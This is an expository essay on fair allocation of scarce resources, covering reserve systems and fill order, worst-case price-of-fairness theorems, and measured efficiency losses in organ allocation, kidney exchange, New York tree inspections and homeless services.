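In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) report that Minnesota and New York, when planning how to ration ventilators, considered giving priority to health workers, who take risks for others and can save more patients if they recover. Both states decided against it. New York's task force feared that this "may leave no ventilators for community members, including children". Pathak and colleagues attribute the decisions to the use of a single priority list, which meant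 the committees could give health workers priority for every ventilator or for none.

A points score can weigh one patient's urgency against another's prognosis, but it has the same limit if all the units go to people in order of score. In a severe shortage, everyone below the cutoff gets nothing, and they may all come from the same group.

### Reserves and the order of filling them

A reserve system divides the supply into categories, fixes the number of units in each, and gives each category its own priority order. Minnesota could have set aside a fifth of its ventilators for health workers and left the rest open to everyone. Unlike a floor, a reserve guarantees a share of the resource. If the repair service reserves half its crew-hours for B, it reconnects 60 households in A and 30 in B. If the bridge is out, B's 60 hours reconnect only 15 households, but A still gets 60 reconnected. Under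 the floor, A would have lost crew-hours to the detour.

When someone qualifies for both a reserved unit and an open one, the allocator must decide which one that person uses up. Suppose a clinic has 10 vaccine doses and reserves 4 for a hard-hit district. Ten people from the district and ten from elsewhere apply. A medical score from 10 down to 1 ranks them, and each group has one person at every score.

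If the clinic fills the 6 open doses first, they go to the people with scores of 10, 9 and 8, three from each group. The reserved doses then go to the district residents with scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4, so the district gets 7 doses. If the clinic fills the reserved doses first, they go to the district residents with scores from 10 to 7. The open doses then go to the four outsiders with the same scores and to the two people who scored 6, one from each group. The district gets 5 doses, the same number it would get with no reserve.

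In an example adapted from Sönmez (2024), *Minimalist Market Design*, an employer reserves 30 of 100 jobs for women. Women get 65 jobs if the employer fills the open jobs first, which economists call an over-and-above arrangement, and 50 if it fills the reserved jobs first, which they call a minimum guarantee. When there is one protected group and one underlying ranking, no order of filling gives the group more jobs than the first arrangement or fewer than the second.

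A larger reserve can help less than a smaller one if it only guarantees a minimum share. In early 2021, Connecticut set aside 10% of its vaccines for hard-hit communities as an over-and-above reserve, meaning they also kept their usual share of the remaining doses. It then replaced this with a 25% minimum guarantee. Suppose those communities would have received 20% of the doses without any reserve. The 10% reserve would have raised their share to 28%, because they would also get a fifth of the other 90%. The guarantee would have given them 25%.

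In Boston's schools, the order in which seats were filled undermined a priority for children living nearby. In 1999 the city set aside half of each school's seats for these children, as a compromise between families who wanted neighbourhood schools and families who wanted choice. From 2005, the software considered each child for the neighbourhood half first. Sönmez and his colleagues found that the results closely resembled a system with no neighbourhood priority, and the city abolished the priority in 2013. In *Reserve Design*, Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018) used the city's data to show that changing the order of filling had an effect similar in size to changing the number of reserved seats.

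With more categories, even the rule that a group gains more when its reserve is filled later can fail. Pathak and colleagues construct a case with six categories and seven patients in which filling a category earlier serves three of its members instead of two. They prove that this cannot happen with five or fewer categories if each patient belongs to at most one favoured group and an underlying ranking sets the order within each category. Six is a realistic number, since Washington, DC, divided its vaccine supply into six categories in March 2021.

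In Chile's school admissions, a student can belong to two favoured groups at once. Some schools reserve places for disadvantaged students and also for high achievers, and rank the two groups differently. Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez (2026), in *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority*, reconstructed nine years of admissions and found 127 cases in which a programme had both reserves in the same year. In 25 of them, the order in which the system filled the reserves left some reserved places unfilled that could have been filled, 285 in total. The opposite order, which the law also permits, would have fallen short in 104 cases, by 962 places. Of the 285 places, 264 reflect how the system classified students it had already admitted, and no rejected student could have raised the number filled.

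### Choosing among the forms

| Form | Served in A and B | Trades one group's gain against another's loss | Guarantees a minimum | Can leave a group with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 3 on B | 40 and 40 | Yes, at a fixed rate | No | Yes |
| Alpha-fair, α = 1 | 60 and 30 | Yes, at a rate that rises with the gap | No | Not if the resource is divisible |
| Threshold, Δ = 40 | 40 and 40 | Yes, up to a limit | No | Yes |
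| Floor of 25 in B | 70 and 25 | No | Yes, in households | Yes, if the floor uses up the supply |
| B in the top tier | 40 and 40 | No | No | Yes, the lower tier |
| Half the crew-hours reserved for B | 60 and 30 | Only when someone sets the shares | Yes, in crew-hours | Not a group with its own reserve |

Three of the forms give 40 and 40 here, and two give 60 and 30, so an observer could not tell from the plan alone which rule produced it. The differences would appear after the next storm, when the towns become easier or harder to reach. Floors and tiers would hold no matter how much the other town loses. Weights, α and Δ would let the crews change course once B became too hard to reach, so they suit cases where a planner cannot predict how hard each group will be to reach and nobody has promised anything. Where a group has a right to some minimum, a floor or a reserve protects it, and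 a reserve also limits what everyone else can lose.

Tiers, floors and reserves are the easiest to describe to the people affected, since each fits in one sentence, but people may still misunderstand them. *Reversing Reserves* reports an experiment in which 1,013 members of an American survey panel imagined belonging to the favoured group and chose between pairs of reserve systems. They earned money for picking the system that gave them the better chance. About 40% of decisions followed the number of reserved places and ignored the order in which places were filled, and about 3% followed the best rule. Participants with more education were more likely to ignore the order, so clearer leaflets alone may not solve the problem.

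An agency could instead publish how many people it served in each group and how many it would have served with no reserve. In Boston, those two numbers would have been nearly the same.

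## How much efficiency can fairness cost in the worst case?

In the storm example, the proportionally fair plan reconnects 90 households, although the same 120 crew-hours could reconnect 110. To judge whether that 18% loss is large, it helps to know how large it could have been. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) proves a limit on such losses that depends only on the number of parties, as long as two conditions hold. The paper was motivated by a practical problem in air traffic. Researchers had designed many schedules that would cut the total cost of flight delays in the United States, but most went unused, ostensibly because some airlines would have lost out.

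### The 2011 theorem

The price of fairness is

(largest possible total − total under the fair plan) / largest possible total,

where each total is the plain, unweighted sum of the parties' utilities. A price of 0 means that fairness costs nothing, and a price near 1 means that it costs almost everything. If a household in town B took one hour to reconnect, as in town A, every plan that used all 120 hours would reconnect 120 households, and the price would be zero. Fairness becomes costly when some parties need more of the resource than others for the same gain.

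The theorem's first condition is that all parties have the same maximum utility, meaning the most that each could get if the allocator cared about nobody else. The second is that the set of achievable utilities is convex: if two outcomes are possible, so is any blend of them. (The set must also be closed and bounded, which limited resources normally ensure.) Convexity usually holds when the resource is divisible and each further unit helps no more than the one before. For *n* parties, the price is then at most

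1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* under proportional fairness, and

1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² under max-min fairness.

| Parties | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

Both limits approach 100% as the number of parties grows, but the limit for proportional fairness rises more slowly. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that an allocator serving only a few parties can be fair without losing much efficiency.

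### Why the limit holds

To prove the bound for two parties under max-min fairness, suppose two towns have 100 households each, and a town's utility is the share of its households with power, so each town's maximum is 1. Max-min fairness gives both towns the same share, φ. The crews could serve either town alone or use an equal mix of those two plans, so φ is at least one half.

Because the set of achievable plans is convex, a straight line passes through the fair point with every achievable plan on or to one side of it. The line has the form γ₁*u*₁ + γ₂*u*₂ = φ, where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. The plans that serve one town alone also lie on that side, so neither γ can be greater than φ, and neither can be less than 1 − φ. The largest total on that side comes from serving the town with the smaller γ fully and giving the other as much as the line allows, which yields at most 3 − 1/φ. The fair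 plan yields 2φ. The relative loss is greatest when φ is two-thirds, where the fair plan yields 4/3 and the largest total is 3/2, a loss of one-ninth, or 11.1%.

Some towns reach this limit exactly. Suppose crews have 200 hours, and reconnecting a household takes 1 hour in A and 2 in B. The largest total is 150 households, with 100 in A and 50 in B, while max-min fairness reconnects about 67 in each, or 133 in all. Proportional fairness does not reduce the total here, because it also chooses 100 and 50.

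With more parties, a plane (or its equivalent in higher dimensions) replaces the line. Proportional fairness means that, under any other plan, the ratios of each party's utility to its fair utility add up to no more than *n*. This condition defines the plane, which weights each party by the inverse of its utility under the fair plan.

Losses can reach these limits in a communication network. Suppose five links, each with a capacity of 1, form a line. Each link carries one short connection, and four long connections use all five links. Giving each short connection a full link produces the largest total, 5. Max-min fairness gives all nine connections a rate of one-fifth, for a total of 1.8. The loss is 64%, exactly the limit in the table for nine parties. Each unit sent over a long connection displaces five units of short traffic, and the fair plan serves four long connections.

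Under proportional fairness, the worst case for nine parties is a network of three links shared by three short connections and six long ones. Each short connection gets one-third and each long one gets one-ninth, so the total falls from 3 to 5/3, a loss of 44%.

### Tighter limits, and parties of unequal size

The 2011 limit for proportional fairness is exact only when √*n* is a whole number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) gives the exact limit for every *n*, which for two parties is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%, instead of 8.6%. The older figure was too high because the efficient plan may serve one party only in part, and the earlier calculation in effect allowed that party to be easy to serve under the efficient plan and hard to serve under the fair one. When √*n* is a whole number, the worst case has no partly served party, so the entries for 4, 9 and 100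 parties are still correct.

Cao and colleagues also examined parties with different maximum utilities, a case that matters more in practice. In the storm example, crews can reconnect up to 100 households in A but only 40 in B, so the theorem for equal maximums does not apply. The 18% loss is more than twice that theorem's two-party limit for proportional fairness. When the smaller of two maximums is less than about 62% of the larger, the exact limit on the loss is (1 − smaller/larger)/2, which is 30% for 40 and 100.

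That worst case occurs when giving B each additional 1% of its maximum means giving A 1% less of its own. The efficient plan then serves only A and reconnects 100 households. The fair plan gives each town half its maximum and reconnects 50 + 20 = 70.

The worst-case loss grows as the parties' maximum benefits become more unequal. If one party's maximum is large and the others' are close to zero, a fair split can leave the first party with 1/*n* of its maximum while the others add almost nothing to the total. The loss then approaches 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50% for two parties and 89% for nine, compared with 44% for nine parties with equal maximums.

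One could try to avoid this by rescaling utilities so that each party's best outcome counts as 1, which Bertsimas and colleagues note is common practice for making comparisons meaningful. Cao and colleagues reply that rescaling suits utilities that only record preferences, but not those measured in meaningful units, such as years of life, minutes of delay or money. If a transplant could give one patient 20 years and another 5, counting both as 1 hides the difference, which is what an organ allocator most wants to know.

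Rescaling utility also changes which plan is most efficient. If utility in the storm example is the share of each town's households with power, the largest total comes from reconnecting all of B and 40% of A, or 40 households in each. That plan reconnects 27% fewer households than the best plan by head count. Measured by shares, the proportionally fair plan of 60 households in A and 30 in B falls only 3.6% short of the largest total.

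### A limit for every degree of inequality aversion

Proportional and max-min fairness are two points on the alpha-fair scale. In 2012, Bertsimas and colleagues extended the limit to the whole scale. For *n* parties with equal maximums and a convex set of outcomes, the price of fairness is at most

1 − min [*x*^(1+1/α) + *n* − *x*] / [*x*^(1+1/α) + (*n* − *x*)*x*],

where the minimum is over all *x* from 1 to *n*. In the network example, *x* corresponds to the number of short connections. Setting α to 1 makes the best *x* equal to √*n* and gives the earlier formula for proportional fairness, and letting α grow without limit gives the one for max-min. For 100 parties, the limit works out at about 64% for α = 0.5, 81% for α = 1, 90% for α = 2 and 96% for max-min. Examples that the researchers built to test the formula fell short of it by half a percentage point on average, and by 2.3 points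 at most.

The paper also measures the opposite loss, the price of efficiency, which is how far the worst-off party falls below the level that max-min fairness would give it. This price falls as α rises. With four parties and α = 2, the worst-case prices of fairness and efficiency are both about 30%, so Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a manager who wants to balance the two could choose α = 2.

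This partly answers Chen and Hooker's complaint that α has no meaning outside its formula, since a manager can now attach two percentages to each value. But the percentages describe the worst case among all possible problems, and a manager who knows the actual problem can usually calculate the actual losses. Bertsimas and colleagues defend their approach for disputes such as the one among the airlines, where the sides would argue over which past days to use as data. A rule that doesn't depend on the data avoids that argument, but it also ignores what a manager could learn from the data.

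### Goods that cannot be split

Without convexity, the loss can approach 100% even for two parties. Bertsimas and colleagues give a case in which the allocator can either give everything to one party, who gets a utility of 1, or split the resource and give each party a tiny utility. For example, suppose a full course of medicine is worth 1 to either of two patients, but half a course is worth only 0.01. Max-min fairness splits the course for a total utility of 0.02, while treating one patient would have yielded 1.

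A coin toss solves this problem. Each patient then has an expected utility of one half, the total is 1, and fairness causes no loss of efficiency. In general, lotteries restore convexity because they can achieve any weighted average of two outcomes in expectation. However, they equalize only the patients' chances, and one of the two still receives nothing.

*Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy, 2015) studies parties whose jobs compete for a fixed budget and can't be split. Each party's utility is the amount of the budget its jobs use. Suppose the budget is 100 hours, party A has a 100-hour job and a 1-hour job, and party B has a 2-hour job. The efficient plan does only the 100-hour job. Max-min fairness does the two short jobs, using 3 hours and leaving 97 idle.

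No plan here is proportionally fair. Switching from the short jobs to the long one multiplies the first party's utility by 100 and reduces the second party's to zero, a large net gain in percentage terms, which rules out the short jobs. The long job is ruled out too, because it leaves the second party with nothing, and any gain from nothing is infinitely large as a percentage.

Nicosia and colleagues show that when a proportionally fair plan exists for *n* parties, it loses at most 1 − 1/*n* of the efficient plan's total utility, whether or not the set of outcomes is convex. The parties' ratios of efficient to fair utility add up to at most *n*, so no single ratio exceeds *n*, and the efficient total is at most *n* times the fair one. With two parties, the loss is at most half.

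The loss is also limited when every job is small. If no job takes more than 10% of the budget, any plan that leaves more than 10% unused has room for another job, so a fair plan with no room for another job loses at most 10%. This limit helps with a backlog of many small repairs, but not with allocating a single liver.

### Demand that nobody knows in advance

Relief agencies often have to place supplies before they know who will need them. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) calls an allocation fair if people in need have the same chance of getting help in every group, or if the chances differ by no more than a permitted gap. It measures efficiency by the expected number of people helped.

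In one example, a committee must place two generators, each able to power one house, in two villages before the week's storms. Village A has a 40% chance that two houses will lose power, and village B has a 70% chance that three will. Placing both generators in B helps 1.4 houses on average but leaves houses in A with no chance of help. Placing one in each village helps 1.1 houses on average, a loss of 21%, but gives a house that loses power a 50% chance of help in A and a 33% chance in B.

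If the supply comes in whole units, the loss has no upper limit, however large the permitted gap, unless every gap is permitted. Suppose there is one generator, a lone house that always needs it, and a village where ten houses lose power together in one week out of a hundred. If the lone house gets the generator, the chances of help are 100% for the lone house and 0% for the village houses. If the village gets it, they are 0% and 10%. Under a rule that permits a gap of 20 percentage points, the generator must go to the village, where it helps an average of 0.01 houses a week instead of 1. Hardly anyone would call that fair. The problem is that the rule limits only the gap between the two chances and ignores how low they are.

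When the supply is divisible, the efficient total is at most the fair total divided by the permitted gap in chances, so a gap of 10 percentage points allows a loss of up to 90%. If the chances must be exactly equal, the loss can again come arbitrarily close to 100%. Suppose an agency has 100 doses for two groups. The first has a 10% chance that 100 people fall ill, the second has a 0.1% chance that 10,000 do, and otherwise nobody does. Each group averages 10 patients. Giving all the doses to the first group treats 10 people on average. Giving patients in both groups an equal chance of treatment requires 99 doses for the second group and one for the first, which treats about 0.2 people on average.

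For some common patterns of demand, fairness causes no loss of efficiency. Suppose demand in every group follows an exponential distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones increasingly rare, and the groups differ only in their average. The efficient plan equalizes the chance that each group's last unit is used. Because the demand curves differ only in scale, this plan divides the supply in proportion to average demand, and everyone in need has the same chance of help. The same is true of the Weibull distribution, a more flexible version of the exponential, if the groups share its shape parameter. For power laws, which allow a few enormous demands, Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the loss stays below a fixed limit for a given number of groups. An agency can therefore learn more about the efficiency lost to fairness from differences in the shape of the groups' demand curves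 than from differences in their scale.

### How to read the limits

These limits are all upper bounds, so they do not predict the loss in any particular case. They also depend on who counts as a party. Suppose each of the 140 households in the storm example is a party, and a lottery within each town decides which ones get power. Each household's maximum is 1, so the 2011 theorem applies and caps the loss at 84% under proportional fairness and 97% under max-min. The actual losses are far smaller. Max-min fairness gives every household a two-thirds chance of power and reconnects about 93, a loss of 15%. Proportional fairness reconnects about 86 households in A and 17 in B, a loss of 6%.

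With the towns as parties, proportional fairness chose 60 and 30. If the allocator decides that fairness is owed to households rather than towns, the same fairness rule reduces the efficiency loss from 18% to 6%, but serves 13 fewer households in Town B.

The theorems also don't account for urgency. They cover rules that treat the parties alike and consider only how much each one gets. These rules make no distinction between a household that needs power for a ventilator and one that needs it for a television. A rule that serves urgent cases first can lose more efficiency than any entry in the table. If the one urgent household were so far away that reconnecting it took all 120 hours, serving it first would leave all 100 households in town A without power, a loss of about 99% by head count.

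Using the plain sum to measure efficiency also needs a defence. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that practitioners already use it, and that it is the only acceptable measure where people can pay one another, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. They regard the plan with the largest sum as efficient whether or not payments are possible. But their second reason depends on payments, and they say their work concerns cases where payments are not feasible. In liver allocation, for example, a patient who doesn't get a liver receives no compensation from the one who does.

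If the total should account for need, part of the apparent loss from fairness comes from how efficiency is measured. If an outage does three times as much harm to a household in B, the proportionally fair plan averts 150 of a possible 160 units of harm, so the loss from fairness is 6% instead of 18%.

The remedy can mislead, because a suitable choice of weights can make the efficiency loss of almost any fair plan disappear. The line through the fair point in the proof gives such weights. For the proportionally fair plan of 60 and 30, a household in B counts twice, and no plan scores higher with that weighting. The loss therefore means little until someone has justified the weights without looking at the plan they favour. If engineers and doctors find that an outage does twice as much harm in B, the proportionally fair plan loses no efficiency. If they find that it does the same harm in both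 towns, the plan gives up 20 households' worth of relief, and the council has to decide whether fairness to B is worth that.

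## How much has fairness cost where it was measured?

The worst-case limits give the most efficiency a fair rule could lose. To measure the loss in a real system, researchers usually apply a fair rule and an efficient one to the same patients or requests and compare the totals. The loss has typically been a few percent, though in some cases it has been a third or more.

### Kidneys from deceased donors

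In 2021, 43,617 people joined the American kidney waiting list and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants, according to Cao and colleagues. A kidney adds more years to some patients' lives than to others', so a system that maximized life-years would pass over the groups that gain least. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis studied points systems that must meet fairness constraints, such as a minimum share of transplants for a particular group, in *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (2013). They found that relaxing certain constraints could raise the life-years gained from transplants by up to 30%.

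Relaxing the fairness constraints increased the life-years gained from transplants by up to 30%. The price of fairness, meaning the share of the higher total lost under the constraints, was therefore up to 23%, or 30 of every 130 life-years. If 10,000 transplants under the constraints each added five years of life, relaxing them would add up to 15,000 more years. The 30% is the largest change in a series of tests, so it doesn't measure the effect of a typical fairness constraint.

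### Swapping living donors

Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. In a cycle, two or three pairs trade kidneys, and surgeons operate on everyone at the same time so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A chain starts with an altruistic donor who gives a kidney to a patient they don't know. That patient's donor then gives to another patient, and so on. A computer chooses the combination of cycles and chains that produces the most transplants or the highest weighted score.

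This objective can repeatedly leave out highly sensitized patients, whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. American exchanges define them as patients incompatible with at least 80% of donors. Their median wait is about three times as long as other patients'. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, measured the loss from giving them strict priority. The rule first finds the largest number of highly sensitized patients that any matching could include, then picks the best matching that includes that many.

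They proved that in a very large pool, using only swaps among two or three pairs, this rule loses at most 2/33 of the matches, or 6.1%. With the mix of blood types in the United States, the limit falls to about 1.5%. The loss is small because almost all of it comes from one rare kind of pair, a type O patient with a type AB donor. Type O patients can accept only type O kidneys, and only AB patients can accept an AB kidney, so these pairs need the kidney most in demand and offer the one that fewest people can use. The most efficient matching leaves them all out. Including one typically turns a three-way swap into a two-way swap, a net loss of one transplant. If blood types were paired at random, fewer than 2% of American pairs would be O patients with AB donors.

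Dickerson and colleagues then applied the rule to 73 match runs, held between October 2010 and August 2013, from the national exchange operated by UNOS, which used their software. In about half of the runs, strict priority caused no loss. The average loss was 2.8% of the exchange's weighted score and 4.1% of the patients matched, but the largest losses were 19% of the score and 33% of the patients matched. No run had more than four fewer matches, but an average run matched only about ten patients, so losing one or two could change the percentage a lot.

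The analysis treats each run separately. By the end of the period the exchange was matching weekly, so a patient who lost a match in one run might have found another a week later. Some of the lost matches were therefore only delayed. Delays matter most to patients who might become too ill for surgery while they wait.

Most matches fail before surgery because someone falls ill, a patient finds another kidney, or further tests reveal a problem. Dickerson and colleagues repeated the analysis with different chances of failure. When a quarter of possible transplants had a failure rate below 20% and the rest had one above 80%, strict priority lost nearly 100% of the expected transplants in some runs. Suppose an exchange must choose between a swap of two easily matched pairs, where each transplant has a 90% chance of going ahead, and a swap that includes a highly sensitized patient, where each has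 a 10% chance. Both transplants in a swap must go ahead, so the first swap produces 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 expected transplants and the second 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. Under strict priority, the exchange picks the second and loses about 99% of the expected transplants.

Dickerson and colleagues also tested priority weights, which UNOS already used in a simpler form. In the example, the exchange would choose the unlikely swap only if a transplant for the highly sensitized patient counted for more than 160 ordinary ones. Weights are easier to compute with than a requirement on the whole matching. The exchange's software considered cycles a few at a time, and such a requirement makes that much harder. A weight only changes the value of each possible transplant before the software starts.

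Later theoretical work found even smaller losses. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) extended the result to exchanges with chains, and *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) reports that adding chains lowers the theoretical price of fairness, eventually to zero. A chain doesn't have to return a kidney to its starting point, so it can end with a patient whose donor's kidney few others could use. But *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), a survey, notes that fairer solutions for highly sensitized patients tend to use longer cycles and chains. Longer cycles require more simultaneous operations, and a single failure stops the whole cycle.

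*Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) estimates that the price of fairness in large exchanges is typically below 1% for realistic populations. The calculation assumes that patients are incompatible with fewer than 40% of donors on average. In the UNOS pool that Dickerson and colleagues studied, roughly 60% of patients were highly sensitized, so the average must have been at least 48%. They say that similar limits can be derived for such pools, but the losses in actual runs are better evidence for an exchange of that size.

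Priority for highly sensitized patients can also conflict with another fairness claim, priority for patients who are running out of time. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) compares the two and finds an advantage in putting the time-critical patients first. An exchange could match the same number of patients under either rule but leave out different people.

### Hearts

*Proportionally fair organ transplantation allocation rules* (Hasankhani and Khademi, 2022) presents a proportionally fair way to allocate hearts in the United States. The fullest figures are in an earlier dissertation, *Analysis of Allocation Rules for Heart Transplantation* (Hasankhani, 2020), which divides patients into 128 classes by health, age, blood type and whether they have a mechanical heart pump. A simulation based on data from 2006 to 2014 estimates the quality-adjusted life-years that patients would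 have after joining the waiting list under each rule.

The rule that maximizes the total produced about 452,000 quality-adjusted life-years. Proportional fairness produced 2.8% less, a rule that evens out waiting times 3.1% less, and max-min fairness 5.5% less. Hasankhani gives these losses as "around" 2%, 3% and 6%. The official rules at the time produced even less, 7.7% below the maximum, as did the seven-tier rules that replaced them, at about 7.5% below.

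The older official rules did little for the worst-off class by this measure. Patients in that class could expect 117 quality-adjusted days under those rules, 115 under the rule that maximizes the total, and 133 under max-min fairness. Waiting times also varied more between classes under the older rules, with a standard deviation of 153 days, compared with 67 under proportional fairness.

But these measures largely leave out urgency, which the official rules prioritize. Those rules sent 49% of hearts to the sickest of three health groups, compared with 41% under max-min fairness, 29% under proportional fairness and 18% under the rule that maximizes the total. Proportional fairness therefore loses little of the total partly because it takes hearts away from the patients in most immediate danger. It also gave 56% of hearts to patients under 50, more than the 51% under the rule that maximizes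 the total. Hasankhani cites the "fair innings" argument, that younger people have a stronger claim because they have not yet had the chance to live as long. Someone who rejects that argument would see the shift towards younger patients as unfair, and the 2.8% loss does not account for what they object to.

### Tree inspections in New York City

New York City's parks department sends inspectors to check reports of dangerous or damaged trees, and their risk ratings help decide which trees get repairs. The city publishes promised response times, called service level agreements, which were 8 days for illegal tree damage and 14 days for hazards. In practice, inspectors usually reached hazards sooner, waits for the same type of report differed between boroughs, and some reports never got an inspection.

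Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (revised 2026), ask what the city could promise with the inspectors it has. In their model, each type of report in each borough has its own queue. The city divides its inspectors among the boroughs, and each borough divides their time among its queues. If a queue receives *s* reports a day and has capacity for *c* inspections a day, the chance that a report waits longer than *z* days is at most e^(−(*c* − *s*)*z*). The city can therefore meet a deadline of 2.3/(*c* − *s*) days for at least 90% of the reports in a queue, where *c* − *s* is the queue's spare capacity.

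Suppose one borough files 4 reports a day and another files 1, all equally dangerous, and the city can make 7.3 inspections a day, leaving 2.3 spare. If the boroughs share the spare capacity equally, the city can promise each a 2-day wait. The promised waits for one day's reports then add up to 10 days. The total is lowest, at 9 days, if the first borough gets two-thirds of the spare capacity. Its promised wait is then 1.5 days, and the second borough's is 3. Under this efficient plan, residents of the second borough wait twice as long only because they file fewer reports.

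Equal service raises the total by 11%. A compromise that gives the larger borough 60% of the spare capacity raises it by only 1.9% and shrinks the gap between the boroughs by 44%. The promised waits are then about 1.7 and 2.5 days.

If both boroughs filed the same number of equally dangerous reports, the efficient plan would also be the equal one. With twice the spare capacity, all the waits in the example would halve, and the loss from equal service would fall from one report-day to half a report-day, though it would still be 11%. Liu and Garg conclude that the conflict between efficiency and equality is large in absolute terms when boroughs differ a lot and spare capacity is small.

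The model assumes that reports arrive at steady rates and that inspectors eventually reach a fixed share of them, so Liu and Garg built a simulation of the real city. It replays 75,076 inspection requests from 2019 and keeps the department's daily number of inspections, but changes where inspectors go and what they inspect first. They measure cost by weighting waiting times by the danger of each type of report, and they count a report that nobody inspects as a 100-day wait. To measure inequity, they take the gap in cost per report between the best- and worst-served boroughs for each type, then add up the gaps.

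Compared with the department's actual inspections, the most efficient policy found reduced the cost by 20% and the inequity by 17%, while the most equitable reduced the cost by 10% and the inequity by 57%.

The most equitable policy cost 12.8% more than the most efficient one and had 48.3% less inequity. A balanced policy cost only 1% more than the most efficient one and had 46% less inequity, about 95% of the possible reduction. The balanced policy changed staffing modestly, raising Brooklyn's share of inspections from 29.5% to 31% and lowering that of Queens from 39.6% to 38.6%.

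Liu and Garg chose these policies using 2019 data, then tested them on records from 2021 and 2022. All three still did better than the actual inspections on both measures, but their ranking changed. In 2021, the policy chosen for equity was more efficient than the one chosen for efficiency. The 12.8% difference therefore depends partly on which year's reports the city handles.

In the simulation, a single citywide workforce that went wherever the queues were longest reduced the cost by about 5% compared with the most efficient borough-based policy. That reduction was smaller than the difference in cost between the most equitable and most efficient policies. The simulation leaves out the inspectors' extra travel time, so the actual gain could be smaller.

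In this study, equity means that similar reports get similar service in every borough. The definition gives no extra priority to boroughs with poorer residents or worse past service. The 1% is the loss from making service more equal between boroughs, and the loss from prioritizing disadvantaged neighbourhoods could be larger or smaller.

### Two ideas of justice for homeless households

The loss can depend heavily on the choice of fairness rule. *Scarce Societal Resource Allocation and the Price of (Local) Justice* (Nguyen, Das and Garnett, 2021) compares two rules for deciding who gets scarce help. Leximin, also called max-min fairness, puts the "neediest first", while LoINC, the paper's own criterion, gives priority to the people who would benefit most. The loss under LoINC is typically much lower than under leximin, though it can be high in some situations. In experiments that included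 data on help for homeless people, losses were well below the worst-case limits.

Suppose an intensive housing program has one place for two households. Household A has a 60% chance of becoming homeless again without the place and a 55% chance with it. Household B has a 40% chance without it and a 10% chance with it. Leximin gives the place to A, because A has the higher risk whoever gets it. That prevents 0.05 returns to homelessness on average, while giving the place to B would prevent 0.30. A rule that gives priority to the household that would benefit most chooses B, so it prevents as many returns as possible.

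A rule that favours whoever gains most is close to maximizing the total gain, so it unsurprisingly reduces that total only slightly. A city committed to helping the neediest first would have to give up that commitment to get the smaller reduction.

The percentage also depends on whether the researcher counts benefits or harms. Choosing A loses 83% of the benefit the place could have produced. The same choice raises total expected returns to homelessness by 36%, from 0.70 to 0.95. Liu and Garg measure a rise in costs and the transplant studies measure a fall in benefits, so a 5% loss in one is not necessarily as serious as a 5% loss in the other.

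### Why most of the losses are small

| Setting | Fair rule | Measure of efficiency | Loss against the efficient plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceased-donor kidneys | Certain fairness constraints | Life-years gained | Up to 23% |
| Kidney exchange, theory for large pools without chains | Strict priority for highly sensitized patients | Patients matched | At most 6.1%, or about 1.5% with US blood types |
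| Kidney exchange, 73 real match runs | Strict priority for highly sensitized patients | Patients matched | 4.1% on average, 33% at worst |
| Hearts | Proportional fairness | Quality-adjusted life-years | 2.8% |
| Hearts | Similar waiting times | Quality-adjusted life-years | 3.1% |
| Hearts | Max-min fairness | Quality-adjusted life-years | 5.5% |
| Tree inspections | Smallest gap between boroughs | Danger-weighted waiting and missed inspections | 12.8% higher cost |
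| Tree inspections | Balanced policy | Danger-weighted waiting and missed inspections | 1% higher cost |
| Homeless services | Neediest first, or greatest benefit first | Total welfare | Well below worst-case limits, and typically lower for greatest benefit first |

The number of groups explains some of this. The kidney exchange study has only two groups, and New York has five boroughs. For five parties with equal maximums, the 2011 theorem caps the loss at 31% under proportional fairness and 44% under max-min. But the heart study has 128 classes of patients, and for 128 parties the same formulas allow losses of 83% and 97%. Those worst cases arise only when serving one party takes several units of benefit away from others. A donor heart usually gives substantial benefit to whoever receives it, so sending it to a different patient changes the total much less.

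Many systems also have several plans that are equally good or nearly so. In about half of the kidney exchange runs, the matching that included the greatest number of highly sensitized patients scored as high as any other. An ordinary optimizer may choose any of the tied matchings, so a designer can add a fairness rule to break ties without lowering the score. Even without exact ties, totals often change slowly near the best plan, which is why the compromise between the two boroughs worsened the total so little. Each further step towards equality worsens the total more than the one before.

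When harm comes from waiting, long delays in one place also increase total harm. If inspectors neglect one borough, its dangerous trees increase both the citywide harm and the gap between boroughs. Liu and Garg give this as the reason many policies do well on both measures. This reasoning applies less to organs, because a heart that goes to one patient cannot also shorten another's wait.

Current practice is often inefficient. New York's inspections and the official heart rules both produced less total benefit than the fair alternatives. According to Hasankhani's dissertation, combining the three nearest geographic zones in the heart rules could have prevented 319 of 3,738 deaths between 2006 and 2014, while also bringing the allocation closer to a fair one. Such improvements don't reduce the price of fairness, because the most efficient plan could use them too. But an agency that starts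 from an inefficient system can become fairer without reducing total benefit.

### Where the loss is large

Losses tend to be large when the people with the strongest claim gain least from the resource, as in the housing example and the kidney swaps that almost always fail. A strict priority rule increases the loss because it applies however little those people benefit. Weights limit the loss, and so does the hybrid rule in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, which caps it directly. But under the cap, the patients the rule was meant to help lose their priority when helping them would cause too large a loss.

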